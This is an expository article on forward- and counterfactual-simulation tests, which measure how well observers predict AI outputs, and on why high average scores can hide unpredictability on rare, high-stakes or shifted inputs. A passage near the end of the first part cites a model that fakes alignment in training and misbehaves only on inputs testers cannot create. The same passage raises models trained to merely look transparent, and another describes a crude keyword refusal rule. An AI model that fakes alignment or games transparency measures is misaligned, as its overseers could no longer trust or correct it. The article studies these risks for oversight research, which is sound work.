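# Predictability on typical inputs and unpredictability on rare ones: what forward-simulation tests of AI systems can miss

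## Forward simulation tests and the inputs they cover

A forward-simulation test measures how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do on a given input. Suppose an observer studies a mail-order pharmacy's customer assistant and then correctly predicts its answers to a thousand routine requests about arrival dates, remaining refills and delivery costs. The next customer writes that she took her blood-pressure tablets twice this morning and asks whether to skip the evening dose. None of the thousand requests was of this kind. The assistant might answer from the leaflet, refuse, send her to a pharmacist or tell her to call an ambulance, and the observer's perfect record is little reason to expect one of these over the others.

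Interpretability researchers, who study how to make AI systems understandable to people, use forward-simulation tests mostly to grade explanations, because a good explanation should help its reader predict the system. Predictability also matters in itself, since anyone who relies on a system has to anticipate what it will do. In both uses, a high score doesn't show that the system is equally predictable on inputs that are rare, high-stakes, or different from the test items.

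### How the test works

The tester draws an input and shows it to the simulator, the human or model who makes the prediction. The rules of the test fix what else the simulator may see, for instance earlier examples of the system's behavior, or an explanation of it. The simulator commits to a prediction. The tester then runs the system on the same input and compares the two. The simulation score is the share of test items on which they match:

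S = E[1(h(x) = f(x))], with x drawn from the test distribution

Here f is the system, h is the simulator, and 1(·) equals 1 when the prediction matches the output and 0 when it does not. The test distribution gives the probability that the tester picks each input as an item, and E is the average over that distribution. In practice the tester estimates S by dividing the number of matches by the number of items. The score does not depend on the correct answer to the customer's question, so a simulator who predicts a particular wrong delivery date earns the point if the assistant quotes that date.

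S therefore depends on the system, the simulator and the test distribution. Researchers choose test items in quite different ways, and changing the method can change S even when the system stays the same. The deployment distribution, which is the probabilities with which inputs occur in real use, enters the formula only if the tester samples from it.

A forward-simulation test also has to define when a prediction matches the output. This is simple for a classifier, which outputs a label, but an assistant writes paragraphs, so the definition must specify which differences count. If "gives a helpful answer" is a precise enough prediction, it is easy to score well on a thousand routine requests.

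Randomness also limits how accurately a simulator can predict a system's answers. If a system says yes in 70% of runs and no in the rest, a simulator that must name one answer can expect to be right at most 70% of the time, even if it knows those rates exactly. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer and may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. They ran the model ten times on each prompt and made the target of prediction a probability, computed for each run as the share of the other runs that reached the same final answer.

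### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The present form of the test dates to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez and Kim sought a firmer basis than researchers' intuitions for judging which models are interpretable. In their forward simulation test, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. They wanted interpretable systems partly for safety, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, so complete testing is almost never possible. Simulation tests have the same limitation, because they also cover only a list of scenarios.

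*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reversed the counterfactual task by having the tester edit the input and the simulator predict the output on the edited version. This is easier to run at scale than a task in which people invent edits. Later work mostly follows this form, so counterfactual simulation now means predicting a system's output on a changed or related input after seeing its behavior on an original one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple case of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too, and the test checks whether it does. In one of the paper's real examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork, and then answered that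 pork belly would not be hard to find there.

In counterfactual simulation, unlike forward simulation, the observer sees how the system handled one input before predicting how it will handle a variation of it. Someone who has watched the pharmacy assistant handle a double dose of blood-pressure tablets can make a fair guess about a double dose of painkillers. But somebody must first have found and run the original input, so a good counterfactual score measures predictability only on inputs similar to those testers already have.

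A test's score also depends on how it treats "I cannot tell." Chen and colleagues allowed this response and calculated precision only over the follow-up questions for which the explanation implied an answer. On a set of yes/no general-knowledge questions, 53% to 59% of the follow-ups that GPT models generated met that condition, and the reported precision of roughly 80% excludes the rest. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every item. Under the definition of S above, an abstention counts as a miss.

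### An early human study

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Participants predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their records. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then, without looking back at them, predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Since only the explanations had changed, any improvement was attributable to them.

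Before seeing explanations, participants predicted correctly on about 63% of the text items and 71% of the income items, across forward and counterfactual tests combined. Two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy in at least one setting. LIME, which approximates the network around one input with a short list of weighted features, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that shows the most similar known example raised it by almost 10 points in the counterfactual tests. The other effects were too small or too uncertain to show whether the explanations helped, with margins of error often near 10 points. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted participants' accuracy.

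The networks are long outdated and the sample was small. The controls have aged better.

### Baselines and simulation gain

One of these controls was the choice of items. The review network labeled about 81% of its test sentences correctly, so in an ordinary sample, a person who knew nothing about the network but judged every review correctly would have matched it about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, which reduced that strategy's accuracy to 50%. The same doubt applies to the pharmacy observer. If the assistant always gives the right delivery charge, anyone with the price list can predict its answer, and a thousand correct predictions may show knowledge of the pharmacy and hardly any of the assistant.

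Balancing does not always remove the problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulators for text classifiers. In the baseline condition, the simulators saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets where always predicting the true label would have scored 0.5. A simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7, so the simulators apparently made many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little, except on tasks with easily confused labels such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may use explanations better. Even so, the result is reason enough not to treat a raw score as a measure of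 how well a simulator knows the system. An observer who predicts the system's output by solving the task himself has little basis for a prediction when the task has no obvious answer, as with the double dose.

The usual remedy is to report the simulation gain, the simulator's accuracy with an explanation minus its accuracy without one. In counterfactual tests the comparison is normally with an outcome-only simulator, which sees the system's original answer but not its reasoning or explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

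normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 0.70 to 0.78 is a gain of 0.08 and a normalized gain of about 0.27, so the explanation removed roughly a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, Mayne and colleagues found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11% to 36.5%. These figures are also averages, and in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction when given the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the genders were exchanged.

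Gain and score measure different things, so reporting one does not substitute for reporting the other. If everybody can already predict a system, an explanation cannot improve their predictions, so the gain is zero even though the score S is close to 1. A large gain may start from a very low baseline and still leave S too low to rely on.

### Human and model simulators

Because human simulators are slow and expensive, much recent work uses language models instead. The evidence that models can replace people in this role is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance. On the general-knowledge questions, it was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people. Hong and Roth (2026) used questions from the same source in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and found that their model judge gave the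 same yes/no prediction as human participants only about 60% of the time. Other researchers train a model to be the simulator. Chen, Johnson and colleagues did this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* to screen explanation methods before a human study, and they warn against treating the trained model's accuracy as the accuracy people would reach. Levy and colleagues' trained forecasters even beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when all of them worked from the same reasoning text. A system that a specialized model can predict may therefore still be unpredictable to the people who use it.

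Explanations raised the average confidence of Hong and Roth's 28 human participants from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy also varied widely by type of question. Without explanations, participants were right on 82% of the follow-up questions that changed a quantifier ("all birds" to "some birds") but on only 36% of those that overturned an assumption in the original question, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions.

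### Rare, high-stakes and shifted inputs

People who worry about what a test has missed may mean rare, high-stakes or shifted inputs. A rare input comes from a region with very low probability under the deployment distribution. A customer asking the pharmacy for its delivery charges in Latin is an example, though a wrong prediction of the reply would do little harm. An input is high-stakes when a wrong prediction of the system's behavior would do serious harm, however often the input occurs. Mayne and colleagues' items include patient descriptions from which a model must say whether the patient has heart disease, and a diagnostic tool would receive such inputs every day. A shifted input comes from a distribution that differs from the one tested. Hase and Bansal's edited reviews contain sentences that no reviewer would write, such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two",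 so they are shifted relative to a test on real reviews. Hase and Bansal kept them, reasoning that the network will handle such inputs in some way.

The double-dose question is both rare and high-stakes. Whether it is also shifted depends on how the tester chose the thousand items. If the tester sampled them at random from the pharmacy's complete log, the question was part of the tested distribution but happened not to be drawn; a request that makes up one in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a thousand draws. If the tester worked from a list of routine request types, the question could not have appeared, however large the sample. Shifted inputs can also be common. If the pharmacy began selling veterinary medicine, questions about dogs might soon make up a third of its traffic, and the test would have included none of them.

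### Unpredictable behavior and harmful behavior

S measures how well an observer predicts a model's behavior, so someone has to judge separately how much harm the behavior does. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone who knows the rule can predict every refusal, so S is 1, but the model will turn away a student with a question about the bombs of the Second World War and help a person who asks for explosives in other words. Knowing this poor rule is still useful, because it shows an overseer where the model will refuse too much or too little. An unpredictable answer can also be a good one. The pharmacy's observer may expect the assistant to read out the leaflet, and the assistant may instead put the customer through to a pharmacist at once. This counts as a wrong prediction, even though it is probably the best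 outcome.

A high average score can hide a rare failure. If double-dose questions make up one request in 100,000 and the observer is wrong about all of them, the expected score on a test that samples real traffic falls by only 0.00001. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds however developers trained the system.

The other claim is that optimization produces such failures because training a system for a high simulation score makes it predictable mainly on the kinds of input the score covers, and leaves it as unpredictable elsewhere or makes it more so. Arithmetic does not establish this. A surprising answer on an unusual input isn't enough evidence either, since the observer also failed to predict the pharmacy assistant, which nobody had trained to be predictable. Testing the claim would require comparing a system's prediction errors before and after such training, on inputs from outside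 the training pool. Training has created a failure if those errors grow, and has left an existing one in place if they stay the same while S rises.

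## What a high average score shows about rare inputs

### Splitting the score by region

To see how a rare failure disappears into an average, divide the possible inputs into regions that don't overlap, such as delivery questions, refill questions and questions about a missed or doubled dose. Let w_k be the probability that a test item comes from region k, and let s_k be the simulator's accuracy on items from that region. The simulation score is then a weighted sum:

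S = Σ w_k s_k

The weights add up to 1. Each region's weight is proportional to how often the tester samples it, regardless of how serious a mistake there would be.

Suppose there are only two regions. Routine inputs make up 99.9% of the items, and the simulator predicts the system's output on 99.5% of them. Rare inputs make up the other 0.1%, and the simulator predicts 10% of those. If the system has about ten equally plausible ways of responding to a rare input, a blind guess would also be right 10% of the time, so the rare inputs form an opaque region, a set of inputs on which the simulator predicts no better than an uninformed guess. The score is

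S = 0.999 × 0.995 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.9941

Predicting every rare input correctly would raise the average score to 0.9950, only 0.09 percentage points above the score for predicting very few of them correctly. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the score (roughly, how far a random sample's score tends to fall from the true one) is between 0.22 and 0.24 points, so sampling noise would hide the difference. A test would need about 29,000 items for the difference to equal two standard errors, and even then only a tester who already knew the accuracy on routine inputs could attribute the difference to the rare ones. A sample of 1,000 contains one rare input on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none.

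A high score does say something about common regions. The mispredictions in one region cannot outnumber the mispredictions in the whole test, so w_k(1 − s_k) is at most 1 − S, and therefore

1 − s_k ≤ (1 − S) / w_k

If a simulator's true score is 99.41%, its error rate can be at most 5.9% in a region that supplies a tenth of the items. In a region that supplies less than 0.59% of the items, the simulator could be wrong about every input and still have that score.

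### When rare inputs become common or costly

Suppose rare inputs rise from 0.1% of use to 20%, as questions about doses might in the week after a drug recall. The two accuracies stay at 99.5% and 10%, but the weights are different:

S = 0.80 × 0.995 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.816

An observer who was wrong about one request in 170 is now wrong about nearly one in five.

Differences in how much harm mispredictions cause can matter as much as a change in the mix of inputs. In the original mix, rare inputs account for only about 15% of mispredictions, but if a rare misprediction causes 10,000 times as much harm as a routine one, they account for over 99.9% of the expected harm. Counting the harm from a routine misprediction as 1, the expected harm per input is 0.999 × 0.005 × 1, or about 0.005, from routine inputs and 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000, or 9, from rare ones. Perfecting the routine predictions would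 raise the score by half a percentage point but reduce the expected harm by less than 0.1%. Raising accuracy on rare inputs from 10% to 20% would raise the score by only 0.01 percentage points but reduce the expected harm by 11%. A developer who chose the improvement that raised the score more would therefore prevent much less harm.

### A bound on the error after a shift

A tester who expects the mix of inputs to change may want a guarantee that does not require knowing the accuracy in each region. There is one, provided that the new mix does not differ too much from the old. Write e_k for the error rate in region k, which is 1 − s_k, and v_k for the region's probability after the shift. The new error rate is

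Σ v_k e_k = Σ (v_k / w_k) w_k e_k

The fraction v_k / w_k is the density ratio, which compares how likely a region is after the shift with how likely it was in the test. If M is the largest of these ratios, replacing every ratio by M can only make the sum larger, so

error after the shift ≤ M × error on the test distribution

The same step works with a ratio for each input instead of each region. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) starts from that version, in which the error on the new distribution equals the average, over the old distribution, of each input's error multiplied by its ratio. The argument assumes covariate shift, meaning that the proportions of inputs change but the way outputs depend on inputs stays the same. In this case, the assumption requires both the system and the simulator to behave as they did in the test.

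In the example, the ratio for rare inputs is 0.20 / 0.001, so M = 200. The error on the test distribution is 0.59%, so the bound is 118%. This guarantees nothing, since no error rate can exceed 100%. The actual error after the shift is 18.4%. If rare inputs rise only to 2% of use, M is 20 and the bound is 11.8%, which is usable. The actual error in that case is 2.3%.

If an input that later turns up could never have been included in the test, its ratio is infinite and there is no bound. A tester who samples only from a list of routine request types is in this position. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the ratio stays below a fixed ceiling or that researchers know it exactly. A pharmacy planning for next year's customers can rarely rely on either assumption.

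The tester could reweight the results instead of settling for a bound, counting each rare item 200 times and each routine item 0.8 times. The average of these estimates over many tests is correct. A single test of 1,000 items can be far off because the estimate depends heavily on how many rare inputs the test happens to contain, so reweighting helps only if there are enough of them. If the test contains no rare inputs, the estimated error is about 0.4%. One mispredicted rare item raises it to about 20%, and two raise it to about 40%.

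### What a perfect record rules out

The pharmacy observer in the previous section predicted a thousand answers without a mistake. If the requests were independent random draws and the observer's true error rate is p, the probability of making no mistakes in n predictions is (1 − p)^n. The conventional upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher error rate would make it lower still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p very close to 3/n.

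Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback say it is very accurate for large n, provided the trials are independent. A thousand test items made by rewording fifty templates are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than fifty items would. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can claim only that the death rate is below about 1%.

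A thousand correct predictions in a row put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the observer's error rate. That is three times the share of rare inputs in the worked example, so he may have been wrong about every rare input but not met any in the test. The bound is much weaker in small studies. Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test predicted the model's output on at most 32 new inputs, so even a perfect score would have shown only that a participant's error rate was below about 9%.

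An upper bound of one in a million on the miss rate requires about three million test items without a miss. A person who needed ten seconds for each item would spend over 8,000 hours on the predictions, about four years of full-time work. A single miss would raise the bound by more than half.

These figures concern error over the whole distribution. To show that the error rate on rare inputs is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 predictions on rare inputs with no errors. If one request in a thousand is rare, that means sampling about 300,000 requests. Testers can reduce this work by deliberately seeking out rare inputs or by using statistical methods other than plain sampling.

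The rule gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the limit is pessimistic, and more so when people combine several of them. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 predictions in each of ten equally common regions, and all are correct. Averaging the ten limits gives an overall limit of 0.3%, but pooling the 10,000 predictions justifies a limit of 0.03%. The objection is fair, but pooling does not help with a region the tester has never sampled.

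### The limits of testing in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began to put software in control of aircraft and nuclear plants. They were counting program failures rather than mispredictions, but the statistics are the same. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement for such systems, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. An engineer running one copy should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

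They also considered whether engineers could repair faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows so much because engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that seldom cause one. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

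Littlewood and Strigini give a simple way to judge a clean record. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean record has an even chance of doubling in length before the first failure. The pharmacy observer, with a thousand correct predictions and no other grounds for confidence, has roughly an even chance of getting the next thousand right and only a one-in-ten chance of getting the next 9,000 right. Stronger confidence has to come from something other than the record. In one example, engineers want an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

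Engineers in other fields get some of that belief from testing under excessive load. A bridge that holds twice its rated weight will almost certainly hold the rated weight. This inference rarely works for software, because a small change in the input can change the output abruptly, and nobody can say in general which inputs are more demanding. The reversal Mayne and colleagues found in GPT-5.2's choices is an example of such an abrupt change.

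Adding more observers helps less than one might hope. Simulators seem to make mistakes on the same inputs, so agreement among several of them on a rare input is weaker evidence than it looks. Software has the same problem. Three programs that each fail once in a million runs would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, and designers of critical systems hoped to exploit this by having separate teams write the same program. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Mayne and colleagues' five simulators were all wrong together so often that, if their errors had been independent, each would have had to be wrong more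 than half the time.

These results may be less restrictive for AI systems. The figure of one in a billion is much stricter than most uses of a simulator require. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Many AI systems can answer test questions in parallel on many machines, so when the simulator is also a model, it may be practical to test a few million items.

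In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but rejected the common reading that their earlier work had set fixed numerical limits. They added that as tests grow longer, doubts about the test equipment matter more, including whatever decides if an output is correct. In forward simulation, this is the rule or judge that decides whether a prediction matches the output. A judge that makes one mistake in a thousand will make about 3,000 in a test of three million items. A simulator that errs once in a million would account for about three of the recorded misses.

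More computing power also does not solve the problem of representativeness. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. The density-ratio bound extends a test result to a new environment, but only if the tester can put an upper limit on how much more common any input will be there.

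### Average-case and worst-case understanding

All these tests treat the system as a black box. An alternative is to examine its internal workings to try to find out what it would do on inputs nobody has tried. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of understanding that such an examination could aim for. Best-case transparency means understanding some piece of a model well, such as what one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) does. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere. A researcher can understand many pieces of a model well and still be unable to answer that question, because the mechanism may be in a part that nobody has understood.

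Hubinger considers alignment (roughly, whether a system pursues what its developers intend) to be mainly a worst-case property, because it requires that no part of the model be dangerous. His "anywhere" refers to parts of the model rather than to inputs, but his main example also involves rare inputs. A model that behaves well in training because it is pretending to be aligned might misbehave only in situations that testers would find very hard to create. A larger test would not help testers who cannot produce those inputs, so the evidence would have to come from inside the model.

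A simulation score is an average-case measure in the corresponding sense for inputs. The worst-case counterpart would be a statement about every input:

h(x) = f(x) for all x

A worst-case claim that an observer can predict every output exactly demands too much. A single wrong guess about the wording of a delivery notice would refute it, and it would be false of any system that answers at random. A more useful worst-case claim covers all the inputs but predicts less about each output, for instance that the pharmacy assistant will never tell a customer to take an extra dose. An observer could be sure of that and still have little idea what the assistant will say to the woman who took her tablets twice. He could also predict 99.41% of its answers without knowing whether it would ever recommend an extra dose.

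It is unclear whether anyone can establish such claims about a large AI system. Hubinger judged in 2022 that there had been little progress on worst-case transparency even for models that do not try to evade inspection, and he expected the deceptive case to be much harder. His example describes only a possibility, and a high score with an opaque region is not evidence that a model is deceptive. The worked example assumes only that the simulator has seldom encountered the rare inputs. Hubinger also warns that developers who train a model against a measure of transparency may get a model that merely looks transparent, and the same could happen with a simulation score.

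### When the average is the right target

For many everyday uses, people need an assistant to be predictable on average. Someone who uses one to sort email or draft routine replies will meet mostly routine inputs and can correct a surprise in a minute. If every misprediction does about the same harm and use resembles the test, the expected harm is proportional to 1 − S, so the score S measures the right quantity. For this user, working out how the assistant would reply to a request in Latin would be wasted effort.

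In the worked example, routine mispredictions account for more than half of the expected loss as long as a rare misprediction causes less than about 5.5 times as much loss as a routine one. An odd reply about parcel tracking probably stays below that limit, but wrong advice about blood-pressure tablets almost certainly exceeds it. If rare inputs were ten times rarer, the limit would be about 55.

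Even where a rare mistake would be serious, it may be better to rely less on the system than to try to predict it perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that nobody has to depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British guidance for nuclear plants, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety must come from separate protective mechanisms. They also point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, given how often human surgeons make mistakes. The pharmacy could likewise pass every question about doses to a pharmacist, and it would then hardly matter how the assistant answered them.

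This means that the rule for passing on questions has to be predictable, rather than the assistant. A rule based on the word "dose" will miss a customer who writes only that she took her tablets twice this morning. The pharmacy needs to test the rule on messages like hers to find out how often that happens.

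## How existing tests choose their items

A tester can learn how an assistant handles a message like the one about the double dose only if the test includes such a message. Most published simulation tests are used to grade explanations, and researchers chose the items for that purpose. Some of their choices exclude the inputs on which an observer's predictions would be worst.

### Items written from the explanation

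Chen and colleagues start from the explanation they want to grade. They have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new questions that it seems to answer, such as the one about pork belly in Casablanca. These two models wrote ten questions per explanation for the general-knowledge task and six for a second task, in which the model being tested picks the better of two replies to an online post.

Next, a simulator decides whether the explanation implies an answer to each follow-up. Common sense is allowed. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. After discarding the follow-ups that fail this check, Chen and colleagues calculate two scores on the remaining set, C*:

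precision = the share of questions in C* on which h(x) = f(x)

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two different questions in C*

As before, h is the simulator and f is the system. One of their measures of similarity is the proportion of words that two questions share.

Discarding questions makes sense for grading explanations, because a remark about pork in Morocco shouldn't be marked down for failing to predict the model's views on chess. But it makes precision much higher than the simulation score would be. With 59% of the general-knowledge questions kept, a precision of roughly 80% corresponds to a score of about 47% if the discarded questions count as misses, and about 67% if the simulator has a 50% chance of getting each of them right.

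The discarded questions are also the ones needed to detect opaque regions. Suppose the pharmacy assistant explains that a customer who misses a tablet should take it as soon as she remembers. A careful reader would say this implies nothing about a customer who has taken her tablets twice, so the test would discard the double-dose question. Precision doesn't fall even if an observer has no idea what the assistant will do in a whole region, because questions from that region never count.

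Generality does not correct for this, because it measures how much the remaining questions differ from one another, not how many remain. An explanation that settled only two of its ten follow-ups would score well if those two were about very different things. Across explanations, generality and precision were almost uncorrelated, so an explanation that seemed to cover a lot was about as reliable as a narrow one.

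Precision is still a meaningful measure, since it fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had rejected. But it had almost no correlation with how convincing people found an explanation, which is a reason not to use readers' approval in place of a test.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to free text. No simulator can guess the exact wording of a news summary, so the researchers split each explanation into small units, such as "mentions the key event", and checked whether those units appeared in the model's output on a new input. Precision is the share of units that appeared. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new inputs for each explanation, and an input counted only if it contained everything the explanation relied on.

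For news summaries, 74 of 76 inputs passed this check, and precision was 0.81 for reasoning written before the output and 0.89 for explanations written after it. For medical suggestions, only 52 of 90 passed, and precision was 0.51 and 0.59 respectively. Most of the medical inputs that failed contained 40% to 80% of the required details. One explanation concerned a patient with persistent nasal discharge, frequent sneezing and symptoms lasting more than three months. A patient with the same symptoms for only two weeks would not count, although a doctor supervising the system would want to know what it would tell that patient.

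Their precision score also doesn't account for additions. A reply that contains every suggestion the explanation led the reader to expect scores 1.00, even if it also recommends something dangerous that nobody expected. The medical figures are rough as well, because GPT-4 Turbo split the medical explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news.

### Items close to real records

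Mayne and colleagues mostly use existing data rather than writing new inputs. Six of their seven datasets are tables of records with 8 to 13 features each, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. They group numerical features into ranges, turn each record into a short description, and pair each record with another from the same table that differs in at most two features. A pair might be two heart patients who differ only in age and cholesterol. Each dataset supplies 1,000 pairs.

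The simulator sees the model's answer on the first record and predicts its answer on the second. The largest normalized gain was for Gemma 3 4B, whose explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%:

(0.812 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.365

The smallest gain was 11%, for Qwen 3 0.6B. Gains varied more across datasets than across models, from 6% on the driving dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the simulators' errors about 30% more frequent, which can't be seen from its overall gain of 34%.

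Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five simulators are wrong after reading it. The term is a little strong, since some simulators may have been wrong without it too. In the breast-cancer data, such explanations were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy as when both or neither had.

Mayne and colleagues use three steps to decide which records can enter the tabular pairs. First, they delete duplicates, so a combination of features shared by fifty people counts once. This gives unusual records more weight than they would have in a random sample. Second, they skip any record with fewer than ten others within two features of it. Third, they build each record's neighborhood from records of both correct labels, such as patients with heart disease and patients without it, and skip the record if the mix is too uneven.

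The second step removes the most unusual cases. A patient whose findings resemble nobody else's in the table has no close neighbors and cannot appear in any pair. A patient with a few neighbors can appear only as the second half of a pair. The third step usefully prevents a simulator from doing well by always naming the common label, but it also removes areas of the table where nearly everyone has the same outcome. A single patient with a different outcome in one of those areas might be the case a hospital worries about.

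The gain also depends on how similar the second record in each pair is to the one the model explained. When Mayne and colleagues allowed pairs to differ in up to three and then up to five features, the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily, though explanations still helped.

### Items that differ from the examples on purpose

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) designed *ALMANACS* to keep a simulator from succeeding by copying the answer to a similar example. They had GPT-4 write several hundred templates for each of twelve topics, including hiring decisions, harmful requests and power seeking. Each template is a short scenario that ends in a yes/no question. It has five blanks, with fifteen possible phrases for each, so one template can produce about 760,000 questions. The questions have no objectively correct answers, so a simulator can't score well just by solving them.

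For each topic, they kept the fifteen templates on which generalization was hardest. Each template supplied 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The training questions use only some of the available phrases. The test questions combine those phrases in new ways and add phrases that never appeared in training, so they are shifted inputs by design.

The simulator, GPT-4, reads the ten training questions most similar to the test question, together with the model's answers. In some conditions it also reads an explanation of each of those ten answers, but never one for the test question itself. It then predicts the probability that the model will say yes. Mills and colleagues measure the error mainly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

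D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the model's probability of saying yes and q is the simulator's prediction. D is zero when p and q are equal. With natural logarithms, predicting 70% when the true probability is 90% gives a D of about 0.12.

Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the model had answered differently, the model's own reasons, and two methods of listing the most influential words. With these, the averages were 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, and they concluded that no method reliably beat the no-explanation control. Explanations reduced the error on some topics and increased it on others. For one model, similar questions with different answers cut the error from 0.19 to 0.15 on sycophancy, the tendency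 to tell people what they want to hear. For the other, the model's own reasons raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about the model's awareness of its situation.

To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. A vague but true description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. Ten human annotators, working on a subset of the questions, also showed no clear overall benefit from the explanations of the real models.

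The shift is not the only possible cause of this result. Mills and colleagues also selected templates for difficulty, and their simulator already had ten answered examples, compared with one in Mayne and colleagues' test, so an explanation had less to add. The two explained models date from 2023 and are small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Size is probably not the whole reason, though, since Gemma 3 4B is about as small and gave the largest normalized gain in the later test.

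The shift is also modest. Putting a new phrase in a familiar scenario is like asking the pharmacy assistant about a missed dose of a medicine that did not appear in the examples. If no template describes a customer who has taken her tablets twice, no choice of phrases will produce her question. The model's answers to the templated questions are hard to predict, but that difficulty is not tied to how rarely such questions occur in use or how much harm a wrong prediction would do. The same is true of other ways of looking for difficult items, such as Hase and Potts's selection of inputs on which a model's behavior is surprising.

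### How much the choice changes the score

In an early example from 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Mills and colleagues cite this as a case where people could not check every explanation, so a model had to do it. The model read an explanation and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each word of a text. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

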